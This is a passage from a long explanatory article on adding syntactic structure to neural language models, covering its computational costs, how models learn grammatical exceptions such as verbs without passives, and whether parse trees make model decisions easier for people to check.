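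The model with one closing symbol per phrase had sequences 23% longer than the model with one pause per token, but it did worse. Most of the gap comes from the continuation task, where it scored nine points lower. Wang and colleagues say only that the choice of symbols still matters at this size. Besides the text, the tree models received a parser's analysis of every question and every possible answer.

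The tree models kept only a small lead on the grammar tests. With 500 million parameters, each had beaten the pause model of similar length by more than 11 points on BLiMP. With one billion, the leads were 1.0 and 0.6 points. As model size increased, the tree models' scores fell by one to three points, while the plain model's rose by seven.

The amount and variety of the training text seem a likelier cause of this than model size, because a plain model has to learn grammar from the text, whereas the tree models had the parser's help from the start. The number of parameters doubled, while the training text grew from 0.8 billion tokens of news to about 100 billion tokens on many subjects. The researchers also changed how they split words into tokens. Settling the question would require training models of several sizes on the same text.

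The SG average also hides that, at the larger size, the tree models lost their lead on agreement, the usual example of what trees are good for. At 500 million parameters, both unmasked tree models beat the plain model on the agreement items by 10.5 points. At one billion, the plain model scored 87.7 and the tree models scored 86.0 and 80.7. These scores are all multiples of 1/57, so there seem to be only 57 items, and the plain model's lead over the better tree model is a single item. The trees' remaining advantage on SG came from other constructions, such as clauses nested inside clauses and sentences that mislead the reader at first. Anyone who adds trees to fix agreement errors should therefore test agreement separately.

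### What the trees cost

Tree symbols make the training text about 2.4 times as long with one closing symbol per phrase and 3.2 times as long with two. With one closing symbol, the web corpus grew from about 100 billion tokens to 233 billion. The symbols also take up space in the model's window, so 2,048 positions hold only about 840 or 640 tokens of text, respectively, instead of 2,048. Training the models with one billion parameters took 385 hours on 64 graphics processors, or nearly 25,000 processor hours.

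Every training sentence must also be parsed, as must every sentence in use if the model receives trees with its input. Wang and colleagues did not measure how parser errors affected their models, and they studied only English, which has good parsers.

Masks also slow training because they are incompatible with FlashAttention, the standard fast software for attention. In an earlier version of the experiments, models with 100 million parameters processed about 62,000 tokens per second in training with ordinary attention, 38,000 with masks, and 3,400 when their heads were divided between two kinds of attention. The models with divided heads had the best perplexity, but the gain was small and they took about 18 times as long per token as models with ordinary attention. The researchers have since rewritten the software but have not repeated the measurement.

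Generating text is also slower. In a test by Zhao and colleagues, the plain model took 5.6 milliseconds per token and the model with linearised trees took 50.9. The extra symbols in the trees account for only part of the difference. The model also has to track several possible trees at once and keep them at the same word, and some trees need many more symbols than others to reach that word. The fastest tree model in the comparison, which uses binary trees and a small separate network to combine phrases, still took 26.1 milliseconds per token.

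Even measuring perplexity takes a lot of computation, because it means summing over as many as 300 trees per sentence. For Zhao and colleagues' model with linearised trees, the upper bound on perplexity was 21.0 with a single tree and 20.0 with 300, and nobody knows how much lower it would be with all possible trees.

Methods that use trees only in training avoid most of this extra computation. The extra attention task that Pham and colleagues added increased training time by 10% to 13%, and their system translated without a parser.

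Wang and colleagues matched the length of the sequences, which is the right way to find out what the brackets do. But brackets or pauses fill more than half of the 233 billion training positions, and the same computation could train a plain model on more than twice as much text, or train a larger one. Nobody has tested at this scale whether adding trees helps more than adding text, which someone deciding how to spend a training budget needs to know.

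### The argument from scale

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) gives a general reason to favour more text and computation. Computing power keeps getting cheaper, but researchers tend to plan as if it were fixed, so they build human knowledge into their systems. This works at first, but when much more computation becomes available, simpler methods that can use it overtake the specialised ones. Sutton's examples include chess, where systems that relied on massive search beat those modelled on human understanding, and speech recognition, where statistical methods beat hand-coded knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

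Sutton writes in "The Bitter Lesson" that built-in knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other", but he thinks they tend to in practice. He argues that researchers who work on one have less time for the other, and that built-in knowledge tends to complicate a system in ways that make added computation harder to use.

The structural masks fit this description closely. They were the most elaborate use of grammar in the scaling study, they prevented the use of the fastest software, and Wang and colleagues did not scale them to one billion parameters. The tied results for trees and pauses also fit, since a pause is about as general a use of extra computation as possible. The plain model's SG score of 88.0 at one billion parameters fits too, as it was higher than that of any smaller tree model in the study.

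The BLiMP results support Sutton less well. The plain model with one billion parameters scored 79.7, while a tree model with a tenth of the parameters, trained on far less text, scored 81.0. In 2022, Sartran and colleagues reported a result even more favourable to trees. Their masked model beat Gopher and Chinchilla on SG, although these two plain models were at least 250 times its size. Scaling has since produced better results, as GPT-5.4's high scores on PoSH-Bench show. For English, then, a large enough model seems to learn most of this grammar without having it built in, as Sutton would expect.

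His stronger claim is that built-in knowledge eventually holds a system back. The scaling study doesn't show this for linearised trees. The better tree model kept up with the pause model on general tasks and stayed ahead of it on grammar. Its disadvantage was that it needed more resources, which may be reason enough to avoid trees in a large English model.

The argument also holds only if a system can turn more computation into better performance. Language models do this largely by training on more text, and for many languages there is no more text. A builder working on one of those languages therefore has fewer ways to use cheaper computing. Even then, the builder should train a pause model alongside the tree model, because pauses also use extra computation without requiring more text, and they don't need a parser.

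## Testing sentences that break the general pattern

Most items in a grammar test follow general patterns, so a model can score well on average and still get exceptional sentences wrong. Skeptics of built-in structure expect it to cause errors on these sentences, because a model tied to the general pattern should fail where the pattern breaks. Whether it does depends on what the built-in structure rules out and on what makes the sentence exceptional.

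| Kind of exception | Example | How a prior could cause an error |
|---|---|---|
| A word that resists a general rule | "The meeting lasted an hour" has no passive | It applies the rule to every word |
| A rare construction | "a beautiful five days" | It forbids "a" before a plural noun |
| A structure the formalism cannot express | "A book appeared about birds", where two links cross | It allows only trees without crossing links |
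| Text unlike the parser's training data | A tweet with loose grammar | It relies on a wrong parse |

The designs described so far supply trees. None contains a rule that every verb has a passive or that "a" needs a singular noun, so a model with the right tree for "The meeting lasted an hour" can still learn that "last" has no passive. But if a sentence has crossing links or is parsed badly, the model starts from a wrong tree.

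The dispute over rules and exceptions goes back to work on the English past tense. In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a small network to turn verbs into their past forms without a built-in rule such as "add -ed", and argued that a single mechanism could learn both "walked" and "went". Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected in 1988 that the network made errors unlike those of real speakers. Pinker later argued that people apply a rule to regular verbs and memorise the irregular ones. *On the Diachronic Stability of Irregularity in Inflectional Morphology* (2018), which used recurrent networks as simulated learners, conjectures that a language tends to keep irregular forms only if they are frequent enough, and that otherwise the next generation of learners makes them regular.

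### How much evidence an exception needs

A calculation with invented numbers connects a word's frequency to the strength of a prior. Suppose a learner can recognise the occasions on which a passive would suit the context, and expects speakers to use one on 95% of them. For any particular verb, the learner combines this expectation with what it has heard:

estimate = (0.95 × w + passives heard) / (w + occasions heard)

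Here w is the weight of the expectation, measured in observations. The learner then hears "last" 100 times, never in the passive. It also hears a rare but regular verb, "defenestrate" (to throw out of a window), only twice, by chance both times in the active.

| Weight of the expectation | "Last": no passive in 100 occasions | "Defenestrate": no passive in 2 occasions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
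| 20 observations | 16% | 86% |
| 2,000 observations | 90% | 95% |
| Hard prior | 95% | 95% |

With a prior weight of 20, the learner has nearly learned that "last" is an exception. It has barely begun to learn this when the weight is 2,000. It would then need 10,000 occasions to bring its estimate down to 16%, and with a hard prior the estimate would never change.

The same expectation helps with "defenestrate". A learner that only counts would conclude from two active sentences that the verb has no passive. But English speakers accept "The editor was defenestrated by the writer", though few can have heard it. Giving the expectation more weight works better for rare regular verbs but worse for exceptions, so no single weight is best for both, though the lighter one does reasonably well on each.

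Real evidence is weaker than this because speakers use the passive in only about one utterance in ten. At that rate, an ordinary verb would go 20 uses without a passive about 12% of the time, if uses are independent. The calculation also keeps w fixed as the evidence grows, whereas a training penalty on every parsed sentence grows with the evidence.

### Verbs that resist the passive

English speakers know that "An hour was lasted by the meeting" is wrong, though nobody teaches them this. They can't have learned it by rejecting every passive they haven't heard, since they would then also reject the passives of rare verbs, such as "defenestrated". They also can't be born knowing which verbs lack a passive, because this differs between languages. In Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, the verb for "have" can be made passive, while the English verb generally can't.

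Leong and Linzen (2023), in *Language Models Can Learn Exceptions to Syntactic Rules*, asked whether a plain language model learns such exceptions from text. They expanded the work in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (2024). English speakers rated active and passive sentences with 28 verbs on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers calculated each verb's passive drop, the fall in rating from active to passive. This drop averaged 61.9 points for verbs of duration such as "last" and 8.9 for ordinary verbs such as "hit" and "push".

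The drop in acceptability from active to passive was only 8.4 for "emit", "radiate" and similar verbs, although linguists had listed them as lacking a passive. A model with the linguists' list built in as a hard rule would therefore reject sentences that speakers accept. Many verbs fell between the extremes. Ratings of "Seventeen minutes was taken by her speech" spread over the whole scale.

The researchers then trained five small models with GPT-2's design on 100 million words of web text, about as much English as a person meets by adolescence. A model's passive drop is the difference between the log-probabilities it assigns to the two sentences. In the 2023 analysis, which adjusted for sentence length, the passive drop's correlation with human ratings across verbs was 0.709. It was 0.91 in the later analysis, which used a different kind of correlation and did not adjust for length. A model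 that only counts three-word sequences reached 0.68 there, so short phrases such as "was lasted by" provide some of the information, but not all of it.

The models matched human ratings less well on a larger set of 475 verbs from earlier research, where the correlation was 0.42. The ratings in that set were less consistent, which limits how well any model can match them. But the models also underestimated how unacceptable the passive is with "last" and "lack", the exceptions that matter most here.

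To find out what the models learn from, Leong and Linzen altered the training text and trained new models. In the original text, "drop" had 3,279 active uses with an object and 1,146 passive uses, while "last" had 723 active and four passive. They removed all but 18 of the passive uses of "drop" so that the two verbs had the same ratio of actives to passives. They did this for 12 pairs of verbs, each with one ordinary verb and one exceptional verb.

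Every ordinary verb became less acceptable in the passive. The drop in its score grew by two to four points on the models' log-probability scale, while verbs whose sentences the researchers had left alone didn't change reliably. Frequency is therefore one cause of what the models learn, but not the only one, because "drop" never became as bad in the passive as "last". The verbs in a pair became equally acceptable in only one of the 12 pairs, and there the exceptional verb, "resemble", had unexpectedly become more acceptable.

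One possible reason is that the models had learned what to expect of "drop" from verbs with similar meanings. That expectation would also be a soft prior, but one learned from the text. Leong and Linzen tested a related idea, that a verb can be passive if its action changes the thing it is done to. They replaced ordinary verbs in active sentences with "last", "cost" and "resemble", producing odd sentences such as "The pilot … lasted it into the water". This made passives of "cost" and "resemble" somewhat more acceptable, but did not consistently do so for "last". Most uses of "last" have no object, as in "benefits that last longer", and the researchers left those unchanged, so even their larger intervention altered only 9.1% of the verb's uses.

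In a final experiment, Leong and Linzen added an invented verb to the training text up to 2,000 times, always in the active. The more often it appeared, the less acceptable its passive was to the models, as the calculation above would predict. Leong and Linzen also count the result for meaning as support for their idea, but the passive drop was slightly larger when the verb described actions that change something, the opposite of what the idea predicts. Their evidence is therefore much firmer for frequency than for meaning.

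### Rare constructions

Rare constructions test whether a model can accept a pattern it has hardly seen. For example, "a beautiful five days in Texas" uses "a" with a plural noun, which is otherwise unusual in English. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, found 2,448 examples of this pattern in a training text of 100 million words, or about 0.02% of its utterances. They trained models on the full text and on a version without those examples.

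In each test, the model had to prefer the correct phrase, such as "a beautiful five days", to all four faulty versions: "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". Guessing would succeed 6.25% of the time. Models trained on the full text scored about 70%, and models that had seen none of the examples still scored 47%. A model that counts runs of up to four words scored 0%. The researchers may have missed a few examples in their search, but simulating 300 missed ones hardly changed the results.

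Misra and Mahowald then removed other patterns to see which ones the models had relied on. Phrases such as "a few days" also combine "a" with a plural noun, and sentences such as "Five miles is a long way to go" use a singular verb with a plural measurement. Without these patterns, the models gave the unseen construction a clearly lower score. Removing more text that was unrelated lowered the score less. Removing phrases like "the beautiful five days", which look more like the construction, had almost no effect.

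Part of the learning was shallower and depended on which words often follow "a" or "an". Adjectives do so about 15 times as often as numbers, which by itself favours "a beautiful five" over "a five beautiful". When the researchers evened out these frequencies, the construction's score fell in both their models and the word-counting model. Their models had still learned finer restrictions. They gave lower scores to phrases such as "a blue five pencils", which people also dislike, even when the construction was absent from their training data.

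These results suggest a danger in rigid rules. A hard rule that "a" requires a singular noun would exclude the rare phrase "a beautiful five days". It would also exclude "a few days", from which a flexible model can learn that the rarer phrase is possible. A soft version of the rule could allow both.

Learning from neighbouring patterns has limits, especially for fixed phrases. In *BabyLM's First Constructions*, Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) tested eight models trained on 10 or 100 million words. They hid one word of a construction and recorded the probability each model gave it. A model that has learned "let alone" should give "let" a probability close to 1 in "He has not been put on trial, let alone found guilty". The table gives the results for the best model at each training data size and for a large version of RoBERTa, which was trained on about 30 billion words.

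| Test | 10M words | 100M words | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let" in "let alone" | 45.3 | 94.7 | 98.5 |
| "Less" in "much less", used in the same sense | 2.6 | 52.2 | 99.1 |
| Repeated noun, as in "day upon day" | 17.7 | 81.3 | 94.4 |
| Comparative word, as in "the more the merrier" | 96.4 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| Telling figurative from literal uses of idioms | 41.7 | 55.3 | 69.2 |

The first three rows give average probabilities in percent, and the fourth gives the share of the model's predictions that were comparatives. In the last row, guessing would give 50. For the repeated nouns, Rozner and colleagues used combinations that the best model trained on 100 million words had never seen, so its 81.3% shows that it had learned an abstract pattern.

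Idioms such as "keep your nose clean" offer no such pattern, so a model has to encounter each one to learn it. The phrase "much less" appeared 765 times in the best model's training text, compared with 439 times for "let alone", but only about 100 of the uses of "much less" had the relevant meaning. Most were comparisons such as "John worked much less than Mary". An exception that looks like a regular construction is therefore harder to learn than its frequency suggests.

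A parse might help separate the two uses of "much less", because the phrase has a different grammatical role in each. It would help little with idioms, since "keep your nose clean" has the same parse tree whether it is meant literally or as an idiom.

### Sentences that don't fit the tree

When a formalism can't express a structure, more examples of it don't help. Dependency Transformer Grammars, for instance, have to learn from a wrong tree for every sentence with crossing links, such as "A book appeared about birds". A designer can avoid this by choosing a formalism that allows such links.

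A word with two heads causes a similar problem. In "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon", "who" is the object of both "met" and "annoy", but a dependency tree can link it to only one of them. The semantic graphs that Huang and colleagues used allow several heads, though their results don't isolate the benefit of allowing them. A model that uses a tree may still predict the right words, because ordinary attention lets it learn the missing relation from text. The risk of wrong predictions is greatest if the tree also controls which words the model can attend to.

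A parser produces wrong trees for text unlike its training data, even if its formalism could express the right ones. It can also be accurate on average but handle an exception badly. Leong and Linzen used a parser to count passives and checked its output by hand. Of 500 sentences it had labelled as passive, only ten were not. But it found just four passives of the exceptional verb "last" in the whole text, and some of those were misreadings.

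For a model with a parse-based prior, the parser's mistakes may matter more than the prior's rigidity. The parser tends to analyze an unusual sentence as if it were a more common one, so the model learns to treat the sentence as ordinary. A softer prior reduces the damage, but the mistake remains in the training signal.

### Exceptions that plain models miss

Leaving grammar out does not guarantee that a model will learn exceptions. Question words provide a difficult test. In "I know who you talked with yesterday", "who" belongs after "with", where the sentence has a gap. The subject of a clause is an island, a phrase that cannot normally contain such a gap, so this sentence is wrong:

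I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon.

Removing "you" creates a second gap, outside the subject, and makes the sentence acceptable:

I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon.

Linguists call the gap after "to" a parasitic gap because it depends on the other one. Phrases joined by a word like "and" have a similar exception. A gap in only one of them is ungrammatical, as in "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy you soon", but gaps in both are fine.

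Wilcox, Futrell and Levy (2021) found that language models without built-in grammar learn that islands block gaps, and took this as evidence against the need for inborn constraints. Lan, Chemla and Katzir, in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus* (2024), replied that knowing the constraint also means knowing its exceptions. They tested seven models on thousands of sentences built from templates to see whether, after "annoy", each gave a higher probability to "soon", which leaves a gap, than to a word such as "you", which fills it.

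GPT-3 chose correctly in 40.9% of the tests of parasitic gaps and 71.6% of those with joined phrases, where guessing would give 50%. The other six models did much worse than guessing, scoring at most 18.1% on parasitic gaps and 30.1% on joined phrases.

The test is harsh because "you" is a very common word, and a model may give it a high probability regardless of the grammar. Lan and colleagues added a second measure, which compares sentences that have "who" near the beginning with sentences that have "that" and no earlier gap. A model passes if leaving out the later object is relatively more probable with "who" than with "that", even if "you" is still the more probable continuation. On this measure GPT-3 and GPT-J, each trained on more than 100 billion tokens, did well. GPT-2 stayed below 80%, and models trained on roughly as much language as a child hears did worse.

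The researchers then added 200 sentences to the 90 million tokens of Wikipedia they had used to train one of the smaller models. Some of these sentences had the relevant patterns, and others were matching sentences without gaps. The added sentences were simpler than the test sentences, so memorising them would not have been enough to handle the test.

| Construction and measure | Before | After |
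|---|---|---|
| Parasitic gaps, direct choice | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Parasitic gaps, effect of "who" | 14.4% | 65.5% |
| Joined phrases, direct choice | 13.7% | 35.8% |
| Joined phrases, effect of "who" | 56.7% | 97.2% |

Lan and colleagues tentatively conclude that the original text contained too little evidence, which would support the case for inborn biases. But the result comes from one training run, and the text may contain indirect evidence that this network could not use. The result also doesn't show that adding trees would help. For developers, an easier fix may be to write a couple of hundred sentences that illustrate the exception and add them to the training text, though this works only for exceptions someone has noticed.

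*Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) suggests that small models may need such examples because they learn each construction more or less separately, and so have little to draw on when they meet a rare one. It intervened on the internal states of a model trained on up to 100 million words to test whether the model used the same mechanism for different constructions with gaps. What the model had learned from one construction, such as questions, transferred poorly to another, such as sentences that move a phrase to the front for emphasis. After 10 million tokens, there was little sign of any such mechanism.

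Plain models learn some exceptions to islands. One cannot ask "What does she hate art and love?", but many speakers accept "What did she go to the shop and buy?", so the strength of this island depends on the words. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) found that language models reproduce these differences closely. However, *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* cites 2025 experiments in which, under a stricter test, models trained on 10 to 100 million words failed to learn two kinds of island. With that little text, a model may fail to learn the exception because it hasn't learned the rule.

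### Sentence patterns tied to topics

A model can also become rigid by learning a pattern that happens to hold in its training text. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) deliberately created such a pattern in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*. They trained versions of OLMo 2, an openly available model, on 21,606 examples that link two names, such as a city and its country. Each kind of fact had its own sequence of parts of speech. Facts about countries, for example, appeared in sentences like "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France".

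The researchers deliberately worded the question vaguely so that it stayed the same when the sentence pattern changed. They then tested the models on the same names, either in the usual sentence pattern or in one used for another kind of fact, such as the genre of a book or film.

| Parameters | Usual pattern | Pattern from another topic | Reworded question, usual topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 42% | 53% |
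| 7 billion | 92% | 51% | 75% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 40% | 84% |

Accuracy fell by 41 to 54 points when the pattern and the topic no longer matched. Replacing words with synonyms while keeping the usual pattern barely reduced accuracy. Replacing them with words of opposite meaning should have made the trained answer wrong, but all three models still gave it at least 90% of the time. Larger models did better when the wording changed within the usual topic, but not when the pattern came from another topic.

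Each topic in this experiment had only one sentence pattern, unlike topics in ordinary text, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about models in general use. The experiment does show that a model with no grammatical prior can treat an accidental regularity almost as a rule. Adding parses might not prevent this, and could even make the sentence pattern easier to recognise. A more direct remedy is to vary the sentence patterns within each topic, as Shaib and colleagues recommend.

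### A fair test of the claim

None of these experiments compares models with and without a built-in prior, so none shows whether such a prior makes exceptions harder to learn. A fair test would give the same exceptions and matched regular sentences to models that have the same size and training text and differ only in the prior. It would also train each model several times and control for any extra computation the prior adds.

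The exceptions should be ones that the prior could plausibly get wrong. For a prior based on trees, "Five miles is a long way to go" is a better choice than "An hour was lasted by the meeting", because a penalty that steers attention towards the subject noun, "miles", could push the model towards "are". A matched regular sentence would be "Five hikers are a long way from home". People should rate all the sentences first, because speakers' judgements of exceptions vary.

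A test must match exceptional and regular verbs in frequency as well as form. Leong and Linzen point out that the regular verbs in their test were all fairly common, so it did not show how their models handle rare ones such as "defenestrate". A better test would include rare regular verbs, on which a built-in prior should help, and equally rare exceptions, on which it might hurt. Invented verbs would let researchers control how often each one appears in the training data.

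The results for exceptions and regular sentences need separate scores. Suppose, with invented figures, that three models perform like this:

| Model | Regular sentences | Exceptions | Average if 5% are exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 70% | 79.5% |
| Soft prior | 90% | 68% | 88.9% |
| Hard prior | 92% | 40% | 89.4% |

The hard prior has the best average score but by far the worst score on exceptions, so choosing a model by its average alone would be a mistake. It would also be a mistake to test only exceptions. The plain model does best on them, but it beats the soft prior by just two points there and scores ten points lower on regular sentences.

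Few published studies come close to this design. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* gave the same text to models with different biases, but the island constraints it tested are general prohibitions, and it did not test the sentences exempt from them. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky also varied only the bias, but they measured perplexity, which rare exceptions barely affect. Misra and Mahowald controlled the exceptions carefully, as did Leong and Linzen, but both studies varied the text and kept the network the same. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a review that covers attempts to give networks stronger biases, says it is unclear whether such biases would improve learning.

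The claim that rigid priors fail on exceptions is therefore well supported only where the prior rules out the correct analysis, as with crossing links. For soft priors, it is a reasonable prediction that has not been tested directly.

A builder can run a smaller version of the test on the models under consideration, using exceptions from the text the models will have to handle. The test needs more sentences than one might expect. With 100 exceptions and an accuracy near 70%, the random choice of sentences alone gives each score a standard error of almost five percentage points, which falls to about 1.4 points with 1,000 exceptions.

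## Testing whether people can check the model's decisions

A prior that adds no accuracy could still be worth including if it helps people find the model's mistakes. A tree has one link per word, published guidelines define what each link means, and a person can compare the tree with the sentence without understanding neural networks. Someone who disagrees with a decision could look for the link that led to it. Kulmizev and Nivre describe the change to neural networks as a gain in accuracy "at the expense of interpretability", and supplying structure looks like a way to recover some interpretability.

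The argument only works if four conditions hold together. Each can fail, as an invented hotel review shows:

| Condition | How it can fail for "The room was not as clean as the lobby" |
|---|---|
| The structure is correct | The parser attaches "not" to "lobby" |
| The decision depends on the structure | The model calls the review negative because guests who mention a lobby often complain |
| A person can read the structure | The reader doesn't know what the label "advmod" means |
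| Reading it helps the person catch errors | The reader sees a tidy tree and accepts whatever verdict comes with it |

If the model's decision doesn't depend on the tree, the tree is not a faithful explanation, even if people find it convincing. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) notes that faithful explanations also sometimes fail to convince people.

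### One review in two designs

Sentiment analysis classifies a text as positive, negative or neutral. A rule-based system looks up words in a sentiment dictionary, then uses a dependency tree to find the words that change their scores. According to *Experimenting with UD Adaptation of an Unsupervised Rule-based Approach for Sentiment Analysis* (2023), the system applies intensifiers such as "very" before negation, and the final score ends up at the root of the tree. *A syntax-injected approach for faster and more accurate sentiment analysis* (Imran, Kellert and Gómez-Rodríguez, 2024) gives the example "I found the location wonderful and the neighbors very kind". "Wonderful" scores 5, "very" raises "kind" to 3.75, and the sentence gets the average, 4.375.

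For the hotel review, suppose the dictionary gives "clean" a score of +2 on a scale from −5 to +5. In the UD tree "clean" is the root, and "room", "was", "not", the first "as" and "lobby" all depend on it. A simple set of rules would then work like this:

| Step | What the system finds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Look up sentiment words | Only "clean" is in the dictionary | +2 |
| Apply intensifiers | None depends on "clean" | +2 |
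| Apply negation | "Not" depends on "clean", so the sign changes | −2 |
| Combine the branches | No other branch has a score | −2 |
| Convert to a verdict | −2 corresponds to 2 out of 5 | Negative |

A reader can inspect every step. If the parser had attached "not" to "lobby", "clean" would have kept its score of +2 and the verdict would have been positive. The reader could then trace the wrong verdict to that one link.

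The steps also show a flaw in the rules, which would give "The room was not clean" the same −2, even though a room can be less clean than a spotless lobby and still be clean. The table shows that this happens because "as" and "lobby" add nothing to the score. A developer could fix this with a rule that makes "not as … as" weaker than plain "not".

Now suppose a neural network receives the same tree along with the text and returns "negative, 91%". The developer can print the tree beside the result, as with the rule-based system. But the network's calculation combines the tree with everything else it has learned, and nothing records whether the link between "not" and "clean" affected the result. The printout would be the same if the result had depended only on the word "lobby".

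### What the readable system costs

Imran and colleagues built a rule-based system of this kind for English and Spanish, with a fast parser. It classified 78.9% of English hotel reviews correctly, compared with 69.9% for VADER, a popular system that uses word lists and simple rules without a tree. VADER can handle the negation in "not good" but misses it in "not in any respect good".

Neural models were far more accurate. The first row of the table below comes from Imran and colleagues. The other rows come from *Polarity Classification with Multitask Learning Syntax Augmentation* (Imran and Gómez-Rodríguez, 2026), which compared the same system with a neural model that received no grammar.

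| Test | Classes | Labelled texts for training the neural model | Rule-based | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tourist reviews, Spanish | 5 | About 250,000 | 59.6% | 68.8% |
| Amazon reviews, English | 5 | 200,000 | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| Hotel reviews, English | 3 | 1,400 | 70.5% | 90.6% |
| Hotel reviews, Spanish | 3 | 1,252 | 79.0% | 92.5% |
| News text, English | 3 | 1,248 | 32.7% | 88.2% |
| Darmstadt reviews, English | 3 | 681 | 41.4% | 82.2% |

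(The system's score on English hotel reviews is lower here than in the earlier paper, which combined the opinions within a review differently and tested on more reviews.)

Imran and colleagues expected their rule-based system to do worse than a neural model trained on similar reviews. They argue for rules because many companies have no such training data, and they cite earlier work in which the ranking often reversed when the training and test texts came from different sources. Rules may well have an advantage in those cases, but in the later results, 681 labelled texts were enough to make the neural model twice as accurate as the rules. The rule-based system's 59.6% on tourist reviews also relied on a dictionary extracted from the titles of the training reviews. With a general-purpose dictionary, it scored 42.8%.

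The two papers report opposite results on speed. In the first, the rule-based system processed about 50 Spanish reviews per second and the neural one 29. In the second, the rule-based system was 1.6 to 9.2 times slower than the neural model. On Spanish Amazon reviews, it processed 71 per second and the neural model 240. The hardware and the reviews differed, but the rule-based system had a broadly similar speed in both papers, so the reversal comes mostly from a much faster neural model. A builder considering rules for their speed would need to measure it against a current model first.

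The rules do make it easy to trace a wrong verdict to its cause. Imran and colleagues traced individual failures to a misspelled word that was missing from the dictionary, a positive word whose score was too low, and the word "taste", which has a single score although it can be praise or criticism. Because they built the system themselves, their diagnoses are some evidence that a developer could repair it, but not that a customer could spot a wrong verdict.

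### Trees that are good enough for the verdict but not for the reader

The fast parser in this system found the right head for only 79.4% of words in English web text, compared with 86.2% for the slower Stanza. The system still judged sentiment more accurately with the fast parser in nine of 12 combinations of dataset and dictionary. Imran and colleagues conclude that parsing only has to pass a "good enough" threshold, and note that the fast parser did better than Stanza on some links that matter for sentiment, such as the one from "very" to the word it modifies.

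The trees need to be more accurate if people are going to read them. At 79.4% accuracy, if errors are independent, only one ten-word sentence in ten gets a completely correct tree. A reader who knows grammar would keep finding mistakes that had no effect on the verdict, and might stop trusting the trees or stop reading them. Showing only the links the rules used would avoid most of this problem.

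Readers might also miss mistakes that do matter. Berzak, Huang and colleagues tested this in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) with five students who had trained for two months and annotated sentences for another five months. For each of 360 sentences by learners of English, one student annotated the sentence from scratch and another reviewed that annotation. Two others each reviewed a different parser's output without being told its source.

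One parser's heads differed from the human annotation in 12.7% of words, but the students who reviewed that parser's output changed only 8.1%. The final student then judged the disagreements, again without knowing the sources, and preferred the human annotation's head in 64% of 444 cases. That rose to 79% where the reviewer had approved a head that only this parser had proposed. Some disagreements were matters of taste, but the reviewers had clearly let real errors through. Psychologists call this anchoring, when people's judgements drift towards a value they have already been shown. It happened even though Berzak and colleagues had required the reviewers to mark each word as approved, to prevent passive acceptance. People without the students' training are unlikely to do better.

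### Does the decision depend on the structure?

Attention weights may not show the reason for a model's decision, even in the many neural designs where the parse acts through attention. A model that puts most of its weight on "not" and "clean" might appear to have processed the review correctly without having done so.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions by changing those weights in trained models. They could often construct very different weights that led to practically the same prediction, and even shuffling the weights at random often changed little. The weights were a better guide to predictions in simple networks that did not mix information between words before applying attention.

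Mixing information between words matters because the weights can then change without changing the verdict. Suppose the verdict is a weighted average of one number per word. In a simple network, "clean" might hold +2 and "lobby" 0, so moving weight from one to the other changes the result. A network that has already passed information along the sentence might hold −2 at both positions, so weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same −2 as weights of 0.1 and 0.9. Only the first set looks like a sensible reading of the review, but we can't tell from either where the −2 came from.

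Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in the same year. According to *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), they found that equal weights for all words worked about as well as learned ones on some datasets, so attention could not have explained much there. But a simpler network given the learned weights did much better than the same network trained alone, which suggests that the weights carry information about which words matter. They also found it hard to train a whole model to make the same predictions with very different weights. They argued that attention provides an explanation, but not the only one. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that neither side has definitive theoretical support.

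*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) argues that a faithful explanation must show which way a word pushes the decision as well as how much it matters. In sentiment analysis, for example, a large weight on "clean" doesn't show whether the model read the word as praise or criticism.

Such tests are needed even when people approve of a model's explanations. *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019) collected about 700 human evaluations of attention weights on news text. People found the weights sensible 93.3% of the time after extra training of the attention, compared with 87.9% without it. Yet finding the most influential word by checking words in order of these weights would have taken about 17 tries on average, more than checking them in random order.

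A more direct test is to change the parse and see how the output changes. *Relational Graph Attention Network for Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis* (2020) compared ordinary dependency trees with trees rearranged around the aspect being reviewed, such as a restaurant's food. The rearranged trees improved one network on all three datasets and a simpler one on two. The shape of the tree therefore affects overall accuracy, but the comparison doesn't show which decisions depended on it.

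Sachan and colleagues' role-labelling experiments came closer to testing this. As described earlier, bad parses were associated with a smaller loss of accuracy when the model had seen a parser's mistakes in training. This suggests a trade-off, although badly parsed sentences are often hard in other ways too. Training a model to tolerate parser errors makes it safer to use by making it depend less on the parse, but this also makes the parse a worse explanation of the model's decisions. The same applies to soft priors in general, because the more easily a model can override the structure, the less a reader can infer from it.

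A builder can measure dependence for a single decision by keeping the trained model and the text fixed and editing one link:

effect of a link = p(negative | text, parse) − p(negative | text, parse with that link changed)

If moving "not" from "clean" to "lobby" in the tree lowers the probability from 0.91 to 0.35, the link mattered. If the probability only falls to 0.90, the tree has little effect on the decision. The builder should also edit links that ought to be irrelevant, such as the one between "the" and "lobby", because a network may react to any unfamiliar tree. These tests are unnecessary in a rule-based system, since anyone can work out a link's effect from the rules.

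### Reading the structure out afterwards

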